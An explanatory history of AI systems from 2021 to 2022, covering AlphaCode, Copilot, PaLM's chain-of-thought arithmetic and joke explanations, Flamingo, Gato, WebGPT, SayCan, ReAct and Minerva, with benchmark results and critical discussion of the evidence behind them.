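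Mike Mirzayanov, who founded Codeforces, had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm, but he compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor" in DeepMind's announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022). DeepMind said in the same announcement that the system was far from winning competitions. Yujia Li told GeekWire that top programmers solve over 90% of problems with a single submission, while AlphaCode solved about 30% with ten, and that the unsolved problems were much harder.

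DeepMind checked whether AlphaCode was piecing together old solutions. Its programs shared long passages with the training data about as often as human solutions did, and most of those passages were standard code for reading input. When DeepMind reworded a problem to ask for the opposite, the share of programs that solved the original fell from 17.1% to 0.1%, so the model was using the description and not just guessing from the topic. Simplifying the descriptions of another group of problems raised the share of correct programs from 3.0% to 15.7%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in understanding the problem.

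Knowing the loss of a system like AlphaCode in advance might not have been enough to predict how many problems it could solve. During fine-tuning of a one-billion-parameter version, loss on new problems began to rise after about 50,000 steps, which usually means that a model has started memorising its training data. But the share of problems it solved kept rising. Li and colleagues think the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones. That raises the loss, which counts every human solution, but helps in a contest, where one correct program is enough.

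Outsiders could not run AlphaCode, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (August 2022) noted that only DeepMind had published an evaluation of it.

### Copilot: Codex in the editor

Codex reached users much sooner. On 29 June 2021, about a week before the Codex paper, GitHub (2021) announced a preview of Copilot, which used a version of Codex to suggest whole lines or functions as a programmer typed. Places in the preview were limited, and Visual Studio Magazine (2021) described a small group of testers, but GitHub's chief executive said that hundreds of its own developers already used Copilot every day.

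A year later GitHub (2022) opened Copilot to everyone for $10 a month. More than 1.2 million developers had used the preview by then. The company claimed that Copilot wrote nearly 40% of the code in files where it was switched on, in popular languages such as Python. According to ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*, developers accepted only 26% of its suggestions. Both figures can be right, because Copilot makes suggestions continually and an accepted one may run to several lines. But neither measures the quality of the code or the time it saved. Chen and colleagues had pointed out that software engineers spend much of their day on work other than coding, such as talking to colleagues and writing specifications.

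CIO Dive reported that Copilot had 400,000 subscribers within about a month of the release. Many programmers had therefore spent months accepting and rejecting code from a descendant of Codex before they saw GPT-4, so they had less reason than most people to be surprised that GPT-4 could write a working function.

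## PaLM (April 2022): step-by-step reasoning and explaining jokes

On 4 April 2022 Google announced PaLM (Pathways Language Model), a text model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it set records on many language tests and gave good explanations of jokes that were not on the web. Its score on school mathematics problems depended heavily on a new way of writing prompts, which other Google researchers had published in January.

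### Word problems before PaLM

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of math word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. Even after they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 7,500 problems with written solutions, it solved only 33% of the test problems.

Because one early mistake usually ruins a solution, Cobbe and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick one. They had the fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked a solution correct if its final answer was right. They then trained the verifier to predict these marks. For each test problem, they generated 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier rated highest. They also gave the model a calculator. This system solved 55% of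 the problems, the best result before PaLM.

In tests with a 6-billion-parameter model, giving the verifier more solutions to choose from improved the score up to about 400 solutions per problem. Beyond that the score fell, probably because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that without a verifier, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They extrapolated this from their fine-tuning results and admitted that the extrapolation was naive.

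Fine-tuning the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, without the written steps, lowered its score from 20.6% to 5.2%.

### Writing out the steps

In an ordinary few-shot prompt, each example is a question followed by just the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the steps that lead to the answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first explains that two cans of three make six balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11.

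The model then gets a new problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

A model writes one token at a time. If it has to answer immediately, it must do the whole calculation before it writes the first token. If it writes the steps first, each intermediate result becomes part of the text it is continuing, so after "23 − 20 = 3" it only has to add 6.

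Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for nearly all their mathematics tests. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems that models solved with and without the steps in the examples.

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
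| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex (2022 version) | Not published | 19.7% | 63.1% |

(The GPT-3 models are later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and their sizes are presumed.)

Small models did slightly worse with the steps than without them, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. Wei and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning an emergent ability, meaning one that can't be predicted by extrapolating from small models, and say the gains appear only at around 100 billion parameters. But in their own table, the steps tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. PaLM's scores with steps rose by about 26 points and then 27 as the model grew roughly eightfold and then ninefold. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these scores look more like a steady climb from near zero than a sudden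 jump.

The version of Codex in the table beat PaLM by six points. Only Google could use PaLM, but OpenAI offered this version of Codex to outside developers, so they also had access to a model that could work through word problems.

Wei and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gains on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that included steps. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the model more computation before it answered, they replaced the steps in the examples with a row of dots, and the model scored 6.4%. To test whether the steps helped by reminding the model of relevant facts, they put the steps after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. When the model wrote only an equation, it scored 5.4%. So the benefit seems to come from working through the problem in words before answering,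 at least for this model.

The researchers also read some of LaMDA's solutions. Of 50 with the right answer, all but one or two had sound reasoning (the paper gives both counts). Of 50 with the wrong answer, 46% had only a small error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the rest had serious ones. The largest PaLM made fewer errors of both kinds than the 62-billion-parameter version. Asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest converted the wire to 48 inches and answered 8.

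It is hard to reach the right number in a math word problem by accident, but models often got multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions right through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is "actually" reasoning.

The steps also helped models with problems longer than their examples. One task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". All the examples used two-word names. With steps, the largest PaLM got almost every two-word name right, along with 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. Without steps, it failed on the longer names. Accuracy still dropped with length, as it had in GPT-3's sums and Codex's chains of string operations.

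Results could depend on who wrote the examples. Three researchers tried to write a prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items. Two failed, and the third wrote one that worked perfectly. A low score can therefore mean nobody has found the right prompt yet. Wei and colleagues conclude that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

### "Let's think step by step"

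In May 2022, a month after the PaLM announcement, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were not essential. The researchers followed the question with "Let's think step by step" and let the model write. Then they gave the question and the model's reasoning back to it, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the first number in its output as the answer.

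On GSM8K, adding this sentence raised the score of the largest GPT-3 model from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples with steps raised it to 48.7%, so the sentence alone provided most of the gain. The sentence contains no information about arithmetic, so the model must have learned the skill in training.

The table shows how much the largest PaLM's score changed with the prompt. In majority voting, the model answers each problem many times and the researchers keep the most frequent answer.

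| Prompt | One answer | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.5% | – |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% | 70.1% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 17.9% | – |
| Eight examples with steps | 56.9% | 74.4% |

All these scores come from the same network with the same parameters. PaLM scored 18% on the ordinary few-shot test, which was more than fifty points below what it could do with a better prompt and repeated attempts. Cobbe and colleagues had projected that reaching 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters if the method stayed the same. PaLM came close to 80% with about one eighteen-thousandth of that number.

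The trick lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the apparent gains on other tests come from the format of the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored either 12.7% or 54.3% without steps, depending on which phrase Kojima and colleagues used to prompt for the answer. On GSM8K the phrase changed the score by only about two points, so it doesn't explain the gain there.

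If one sentence works almost as well as eight examples, the examples may mostly tell the model to reason in steps without teaching it how. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, a 2023 survey by Yu, He and colleagues, describes an experiment that supports this. Completely wrong reasoning in the examples helped about as much as correct reasoning, provided each step followed on from the one before. Pan and colleagues had found a similar effect with random labels.

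### PaLM's scores

Google reported that PaLM solved 58% of GSM8K problems with eight examples in the prompt. (Wei and colleagues list 56.9%, or 58.6% when a calculator does the arithmetic.) The previous best was 55%, which OpenAI got from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a calculator and a verifier. The test has only about a thousand problems, so luck could account for much of the three-point lead. The more important difference is that OpenAI's system needed thousands of training problems and 100 attempts at every test problem, while PaLM needed eight examples and one attempt.

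Narang and Chowdhery compare PaLM's score with the average of 60% for children aged 9 to 12, the age group for whom the questions were written. That makes PaLM about as good as an average child on these problems and well below the bright middle-school student that Cobbe and colleagues had in mind. Google suspects that PaLM's vocabulary helped, because it gives every digit its own token. (Google later trained PaLM further on mathematics to make Minerva.)

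PaLM also beat the few-shot scores of earlier large models, such as GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 widely used English-language tests. The tests included trivia, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. The comparison leaves out models fine-tuned for a single test, which had beaten GPT-3 by wide margins on some reading tasks.

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 150 unusual tasks, such as guessing a film from a string of emoji. Google compared PaLM with Gopher and Chinchilla on 58 of them. The average score rose with size in a log-linear way:

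average score ≈ a + b × log(number of parameters)

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points. The improvement had not levelled off and followed much the same pattern as in earlier models. With five examples per task, the largest PaLM also beat the average score of the people who had tried the same tasks. However, an average over 58 tasks changes more smoothly than the scores on individual tasks. Some abilities may stay near zero and then climb, as PaLM's step-by-step arithmetic did, so the trend gives little help in predicting which task a larger model will be able to do next.

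Only 5% of PaLM's training data was code, but with a few examples in the prompt it wrote code about as well as the 12-billion-parameter Codex, which had trained on 50 times as much Python. PaLM has 45 times as many parameters, so it needed less code but not less computing. Google's explanation is that large models carry over more of what they learn from ordinary text and other programming languages.

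Google also trained a version called PaLM-Coder on more Python and tested it on DeepFix, a collection of C programs that do not compile, meaning the computer cannot translate them into a form it can run. PaLM-Coder got 82.1% of them to compile, compared with 71.7% for the previous best system. This is a weaker standard than HumanEval's, because a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing.

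### The jokes

Google said in its announcement that PaLM could give "high quality explanations for novel jokes not found on the web". It illustrated this with one joke and gave no score. The joke, described in The Decoder's *Google PaLM*, plays on "pod", which means both a group of whales and a cluster of Google's AI chips. The prompt contained two other jokes with their explanations, followed by the new joke and a request to explain it.

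Google's full paper showed more examples. Its authors wrote all the jokes themselves, according to a passage quoted in The Next Web (2022), though the jokes share "abstract premises" with existing ones, such as wordplay and the reversal of expectations. Vice's *Google is teaching AI to explain your jokes to you* reproduces one that has no punchline. The joke is a question about the difference between a zebra and an umbrella, and the answer is that one is a striped animal related to horses and the other keeps the rain off. PaLM called this an anti-joke and explained that the listener expects a funny answer and gets an obvious one.

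A handful of good explanations is enough to show that PaLM can sometimes explain jokes, because guessing can produce the right answer to a multiple-choice question but not a good explanation of an anti-joke. The jokes were new, so PaLM can't have copied the explanations from its training data. The two examples in the prompt showed what an explanation looks like, but they didn't include the reason the zebra joke was funny.

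Google's example of PaLM explaining a joke can't show how often the model succeeds. If a model explains one joke in five well and researchers try it on 20 jokes, the chance of getting at least three good explanations is about 79%, so they would usually have enough for an impressive picture. The announcement does not say how many jokes Google tried or how it chose the one it showed. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 on made-up words, it avoided this problem by printing every result. Its example of GPT-4 explaining a funny image, a year after PaLM, has the same weakness.

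The announcement also doesn't show how PaLM would respond to a sentence that isn't a joke, or how GPT-3 or the smaller versions of PaLM did with the same jokes. Without results from those other models, a reader can't tell whether the ability was new or whether earlier models had it and nobody had tested them.

Geoffrey Hinton later said PaLM's joke explanations were one of the things that alarmed him about AI, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. He said in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* that he had always regarded understanding why a joke is funny as a criterion of real understanding.

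### Later tests of joke explanation

Researchers have since tested some of what Google's demonstration left out, though mostly on other models. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, found that ChatGPT explained real jokes accurately but also made up explanations for jokes that made no sense. This is a serious problem for treating a good explanation as proof of understanding, since a person who gets jokes should notice when there isn't one. When they asked ChatGPT for jokes 1,008 times, over 90% of the results were the same 25 jokes.

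*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) has the largest test of joke explanation among these studies. The researchers collected 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types: puns on a word with two meanings, puns on words that sound alike, general jokes from Reddit, and Reddit jokes about news or celebrities. Eight models explained every joke with no examples in the prompt. One of the researchers, who has degrees in linguistics, gave each of the 4,800 explanations up to five points for accuracy and five for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it got at least four for both.

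No model explained all four types of joke reliably. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, did best. Puns on double meanings were the easiest to explain. Puns on similar sounds were harder, probably because the models learned from written text and have only indirect evidence of how words sound. Topical jokes were the hardest. One suggests that the detergent brand Tide could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because of a new teenage snack market, a reference to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The three full-size models shown in this example recognized the reference, but their smaller versions missed it. The small GPT-4o explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters.

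The odds of explaining a joke well were about 5.5 times as high for the larger version of a model as for the smaller one. This fits the idea that explaining a joke depends partly on how many facts a model has stored, as GPT-3's trivia scores did. Two models trained specifically to reason at length did no better than the rest.

The study has its own weaknesses. The models had probably seen most of the jokes in training, though Loakman and colleagues checked a sample and found that ready-made explanations were rare online. Two outside raters scored 320 of the explanations and agreed with the main rater about 80% of the time on whether an explanation was good. PaLM was not among the eight models tested, so the results don't show how it would have scored. Those eight models were also well behind the best by 2026.

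Language models' errors on puns are often basic. *Who's Laughing Now?*, a 2025 survey of research on computers and humour, lists several from earlier work, such as failing to notice that a joke is a pun or picking the wrong second meaning. It also reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 explained jokes about 2.5% to 4% better when given audio of them being read aloud, which supports the explanation about sounds.

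Other tests ask the model to choose an answer, so nobody has to grade explanations. In one task from *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), a model reads a description of a New Yorker cartoon and picks the caption that won the magazine's contest from five options. The other four belong to different cartoons, so a model can do well by matching the subject without understanding the joke. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) compared five leading models with human players over 9,894 rounds of Cards Against Humanity, a game in which players pick the funniest card to complete a sentence. The models agreed with people only modestly and agreed with each other much more, partly because they favoured cards in certain positions. The game tests taste, so a model could do badly at it and still be able to explain why someone else found a joke funny.

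*Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026) proposes stricter criteria for joke explanations. An explanation must identify the true source of the humour, rely only on the joke and on common-sense assumptions it states openly, and add no unsupported facts. The invented explanations that Jentzsch and Kersting reported would fail the last criterion. So far the researchers have applied the criteria mostly by hand to a small set of examples.

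## Gato and Flamingo (April–May 2022): one network for images, games and robots

PaLM handled only text. Within about six weeks of PaLM's announcement, DeepMind described two systems that could also take in other kinds of data. Flamingo answers questions about pictures and videos. Gato plays video games, captions images, chats and controls a robot arm. Both work by predicting the next token, as GPT-3 does. To build systems that act, other researchers instead connected a language model to a web browser, a kitchen robot or a simulated house.

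### Flamingo: prompts that contain pictures

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) extended GPT-3's few-shot prompting to images. A prompt could contain a photo of a lighthouse with the text "What is this building for? Guiding ships", then a photo of a windmill with the same question and no answer. Flamingo would then continue the text, ideally with "Grinding grain".

DeepMind built Flamingo by connecting two networks it had already trained, the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla and a network that turns images into numerical features. The team kept the parameters of both fixed and trained new parts to connect them. One new part condenses each image or video into 64 vectors. New layers between Chinchilla's own layers let those vectors affect the next token. Flamingo multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α), where α starts at zero, so it initially gives exactly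 the same output as Chinchilla. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter version, also training the language model lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 62.7, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned from text.

The training data came from the web and included no hand-labelled datasets. It was made up of 43 million pages with text and images in their original order, about 2.1 billion captioned images and 27 million short videos. Without the pages, the small version's score fell sharply, to 53.4.

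The team tested Flamingo on 16 sets of questions, captions and classification tasks. The table shows four of them.

| Test | Questions about | No solved examples | 32 examples | Best fine-tuned model (training examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | Images, needing outside knowledge | 50.6 | 57.8 | 54.4 (10,000) |
| VQAv2 | Images in general | 56.3 | 67.6 | 80.2 (444,000) |
| iVQA | Instructional videos | 40.7 | 45.3 | 35.4 (6,000) |
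| TextVQA | Writing in images | 35.0 | 37.9 | 54.7 (20,000) |

(The prompts in the third column still contained two examples, but without their images.)

With 32 examples, Flamingo beat every published result from a model given few or no examples. It also beat the best fine-tuned model on six of the 16 tests. Fine-tuned models did better on nine others, often by a wide margin, and the last test had no fine-tuned result for comparison. The team had used five of the tests to make design choices, which could have inflated Flamingo's scores on them, but four of its six wins over fine-tuned models came from the other eleven.

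Alayrac and colleagues report that Flamingo sometimes invented details, classified images less well than models built for that task, and was sensitive to the choice of examples it was given. Their sample conversations about pictures were hand-picked, as Google's joke explanations were, so the test scores are much better evidence. Those scores show that a general model could answer free-form questions about images eleven months before OpenAI announced GPT-4's image input.

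### How Gato turns everything into tokens

Flamingo can only write text. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) introduced Gato, whose output can also be a button press or a movement of a robot arm. To train one network on all of these, they converted every kind of data into a single sequence:

- Text becomes pieces of words, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes squares of 16 × 16 pixels in reading order. A small network turns each square into a vector that takes one place in the sequence, like a token.
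- A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- A continuous value, such as a joint movement, goes into one of 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1. The bins have the numbers 32,000 to 33,023.

For example, a movement command of 0.5 lies three quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it goes into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Commands always lie between −1 and 1, but sensor readings may not, so the team first compresses them:

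F(x) = sign(x) × ln(100|x| + 1) / ln(100 × 256 + 1)

A reading of 256 becomes 1 and one of 0.01 becomes about 0.07, so the bins can cover large readings and still separate small ones.

Within a task, the sequence goes moment by moment. For the robot arm, each moment consists of the camera images and joint readings, then a separator, then the tokens for the action. Training works as it does for a language model, except that the loss counts only some of the tokens:

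loss = −Σ m × ln p(token, given the tokens before it)

Here m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and sensor readings, so Gato learned to predict an expert's next action but not what the camera would show afterwards.

To make Gato perform a task, the team runs this loop:

1. They put part of a successful recording of the task in the prompt. Different tasks can look the same at the start, and the recording helps to settle which one this is.
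2. The game or robot supplies its current observation, which software converts into tokens and adds to the sequence.
3. Gato predicts the first token of the action, then the next, until the action is complete.
4. Software converts the tokens back into a button press or an arm movement and carries it out.
5. The new observation joins the sequence and the loop repeats.

Gato uses the same parameters for every task. The robot arm needs a new action 20 times a second, so the team kept Gato to 1.2 billion parameters, under 1% of GPT-3's size.

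### Copying the specialists

For Gato's simulated tasks, DeepMind recorded attempts by separate specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score as feedback. It kept the attempts that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. Gato trained on these recordings, with text and captioned images making up about 15% of the mix.

DeepMind counts 604 tasks for Gato, probably 596 control tasks plus eight datasets of text and images. On a scale where random actions score 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the control tasks. This is impressive for one small network, but the count makes its range look wider than it was, because 254 of the tasks come from DM Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments, and another 110 are versions of one set of simulated physics problems.

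Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of the 51 Atari games in the main set, including Pong and Tennis, and more than doubled it on 11. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 games, so learning other tasks seems to have lowered Gato's Atari scores. On the other seven games, the specialists that the Atari-only network learned from had done worse than the average human, and a network that learns by copying is limited by the skill of what it copies. Reed and colleagues expect a larger network to do better, and their tests with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters showed consistent gains.

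In the robot test, an arm had 20 seconds to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The blocks had shapes that were not in the training data. Gato succeeded about as often as a system trained only on stacking. Its success rate was 24.5% on one group of shapes and 66.5% on another, compared with 23% and 66% for the stacking-only system, with 200 attempts per group.

Its conversation was much weaker. Reed and colleagues say that Gato's replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

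### Tasks Gato had not trained on

GPT-3 could pick up an unfamiliar task from examples in the prompt. Gato mostly could not. In early tests on new environments, adding a demonstration to the prompt made no significant difference. One likely reason is that Gato's prompt holds only 1,024 tokens and images use them up quickly. The robot's two camera images come to 128 tokens at full size, so the prompt holds at most eight moments, or less than half a second of experience. (The team gave the running model some additional memory of earlier moments.)

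Reed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gato on demonstrations of each new task. They left four tasks out of training and used the 364-million-parameter version to save computing. Pretraining on all the other data worked best for two of the tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly task. For collecting apples in DM Lab, pretraining on other DM Lab tasks alone did just as well. On the Atari game Boxing, a network trained from scratch beat all the pretrained ones, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data.

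Gato adapted best to new block-stacking tasks. With ten demonstrations of stacking the unfamiliar shapes, it matched the agent that had produced those demonstrations. In a harder test, Gato had to put the blue block on the green one. Every stacking example in its original training had put red on blue. A person steered the arm through 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes. After training on these and some simulated demonstrations, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

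Earlier training can make a new task much easier to learn, at least when the new task resembles the old ones. But Gato needed demonstrations of the new task and further training on them, which changed its parameters.

### Language models that use a browser or a robot

A language model can already write an instruction such as "pick up the sponge". If software carries out the instruction and describes the result in text, the model can choose the next step without training on recordings of the whole task.

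OpenAI's version of this, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021), still needed a lot of training. It fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a summary that included the question and the text of the current page, then issued a command such as search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After at most 100 steps it wrote an answer with references. GPT-3 did not know the commands, so the team collected about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser to train it. They also collected about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better, and used these to train a second model to rate answers. The best system wrote 64 answers and kept the one with the highest rating, much as OpenAI had done with its verifier for word problems.

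People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. It still did worse than people on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, though it did better than GPT-3. On that test, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative.

Google's SayCan put PaLM in charge of a robot in an office kitchen in April 2022. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, did not let PaLM move the arm. They trained the robot separately in short skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can, and gave PaLM the job of choosing among them. The choice depends on two numbers:

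score of a skill = P(skill is a useful next step) × P(skill would succeed now)

PaLM supplies the first number, and a network trained by reinforcement learning estimates the second from the robot's camera. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4. If the network estimates their chances of success at 0.05 and 0.9, multiplying gives scores of 0.025 and 0.36, so the robot goes to find a sponge. It then repeats the calculation for the next step.

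The team gave the robot 101 instructions. In a copy of the kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 81% and carried out 60%. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the copy fell from 84% to 67%. With FLAN, an older Google language model, in place of PaLM, the share was 70%. Ahn and colleagues describe the difference between PaLM and FLAN as the first evidence that a better language model makes a better robot.

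SayCan's plans were often better than its movements. After the team added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly but completed only a third of them. It also had trouble with requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple", though having PaLM write an explanation before choosing a skill helped.

In *ReAct* (October 2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues got PaLM to take actions without extra training. Their prompts contained one to six written examples in which a person's thoughts alternated with actions and their results. PaLM then continued in the same format. For example, it might write that it needed to know when a magazine began, issue a search command, read the result and decide what to look up next.

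Yao and colleagues first tested this with a simple Wikipedia tool on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two articles. PaLM answered 27.4% correctly, slightly fewer than the 29.4% it got with chain-of-thought prompting and no tool. In 200 solutions the researchers read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought and none with ReAct. But ReAct made more reasoning errors and sometimes kept repeating the same step. Combining the two methods raised the score to 35.1%, far below the 67.5% of the best fine-tuned system.

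ReAct did much better on tasks that consist mainly of actions. ALFWorld is a simulated house described in text, where the player does tasks such as finding some paper and examining it under a desk lamp. PaLM completed 71% of the games with the best of six ReAct prompts and averaged 57% over all six. The best prompt without the written thoughts completed 45%, and an agent trained on 100,000 expert recordings per type of task completed 37%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million real products, ReAct bought a fully suitable item 40.0% of the time, compared with about 29% for trained agents and 59.6% for human experts.

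*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these results and attributes ReAct's success on ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples and the test tasks. It reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could spoil ReAct's performance. The similarity explanation is plausible, since Yao and colleagues used examples of the same task type as each test. But it can't easily account for the whole gap between 45% and 71%, because the prompts with and without thoughts used the same recordings. It may explain why so few examples were enough.

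Yao and colleagues also report that GPT-3 did better than PaLM on some of the same tests. Outsiders could use GPT-3, so other developers could have built a similar agent several months before GPT-4.

### What a new task required

The systems were general in different ways, which shows most clearly in what someone had to do to give them a new task.

| System | What a new task required | Main limit |
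|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Up to 32 examples in the prompt | Could only write text |
| Gato | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Gained little from a demonstration in the prompt |
| WebGPT | Probably new recordings and human ratings, if the tool changed | Did one job, answering questions from the web |
| SayCan | One sentence, if the robot already had the skills | Each new movement needed separate training |
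| ReAct | One to six worked examples | Could act only through text commands |

Gato had the widest range of outputs but needed the most preparation for each task. The language models had learned a lot about how people do things, such as where they usually put desk lamps, before anyone gave them a task, but they needed other software to act.

Later agents mostly started from language models. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers using language models to plan a robot's steps, and lists the scarcity of robot data among the main obstacles to training large models for robots directly. ReAct's loop of thought, action and observation also lasted, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on a form of 3D printing, still describes it as a general method.

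Later work also reused part of Gato's approach. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) started with a language model that could already process images and fine-tuned it on 2.2 million recordings of robots, games and phone apps, representing actions as tokens, as Gato did. They then trained it further by trial and error in simulators. Unlike Gato, it receives each task as a written instruction. They say it outperforms Gato in many settings, but they changed so much that the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from starting with a language model.

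## Minerva (June 2022): competition mathematics

On 30 June 2022, a team at Google Research announced Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages full of formulas. Minerva solved half of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best published score had been 6.9%. It tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer. Outside forecasters had not expected such a score so soon.

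Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) write in *Minerva* that many people then believed such problems would require new network designs, outside tools or perhaps "a more profound paradigm shift". Minerva had none of these and could not use a calculator.

### How Google made Minerva

Programs that strip web pages down to plain text often drop mathematical symbols and formatting. A formula such as x² + 1 might reach the model as "x2 + 1", or not at all. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) selected pages whose code showed that they contained mathematics and cleaned them without removing the formulas, which were mostly in LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to type them. About a fifth of the pages used another format, which the team discarded.

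The web pages came to 17.5 billion tokens, and 1.2 million papers from the preprint server arXiv added another 21 billion, for a total of 38.5 billion. The team mixed in ordinary text from PaLM's original training data, which made up about 5% of the mix. They then continued training three versions of PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, to predict the next token. The smallest trained on 164 billion tokens, about four passes through the mathematical data. The largest trained on only 26 billion, less than one full pass, over 29 days.

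This is task-specific training, meaning extra training on data chosen for the kind of task in the test. But the data was general technical writing, not the practice problems that come with MATH. When the team separately trained the 8-billion-parameter Minerva on those problems, its score fell from 14.1% to 13.4% or lower. The same problems raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6%, still far below Minerva's.

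For MATH, the prompt contained four problems with step-by-step solutions. A program then compared Minerva's final answer with the official one. It treated equivalent forms such as 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal, but did not check the reasoning.

### Majority voting

Majority voting keeps the most common final answer among many solutions, as it did for PaLM's word problems. Here is an invented example with ten solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 12.

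| Final answer | Number of solutions |
|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 4 |
| 24 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 |
| 36 | 1 |

Six of the ten solutions are wrong, so a single solution would be right only 40% of the time, but 12 still wins because it gets the most votes. (Despite its name, majority voting doesn't require a majority.) The method works for the same reason as AlphaCode's grouping of programs by their outputs: correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones usually reach different answers. Voting fails when one mistake is very common. If five of the ten solutions contained the same misreading of the problem and got 24, then 24 would win, and more solutions wouldn't help.

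How many solutions a vote needs depends on how close it is. If the model gives the leading answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, a rough calculation in Lewkowycz and colleagues' appendix implies that the leader stands out clearly after about

k = 4 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

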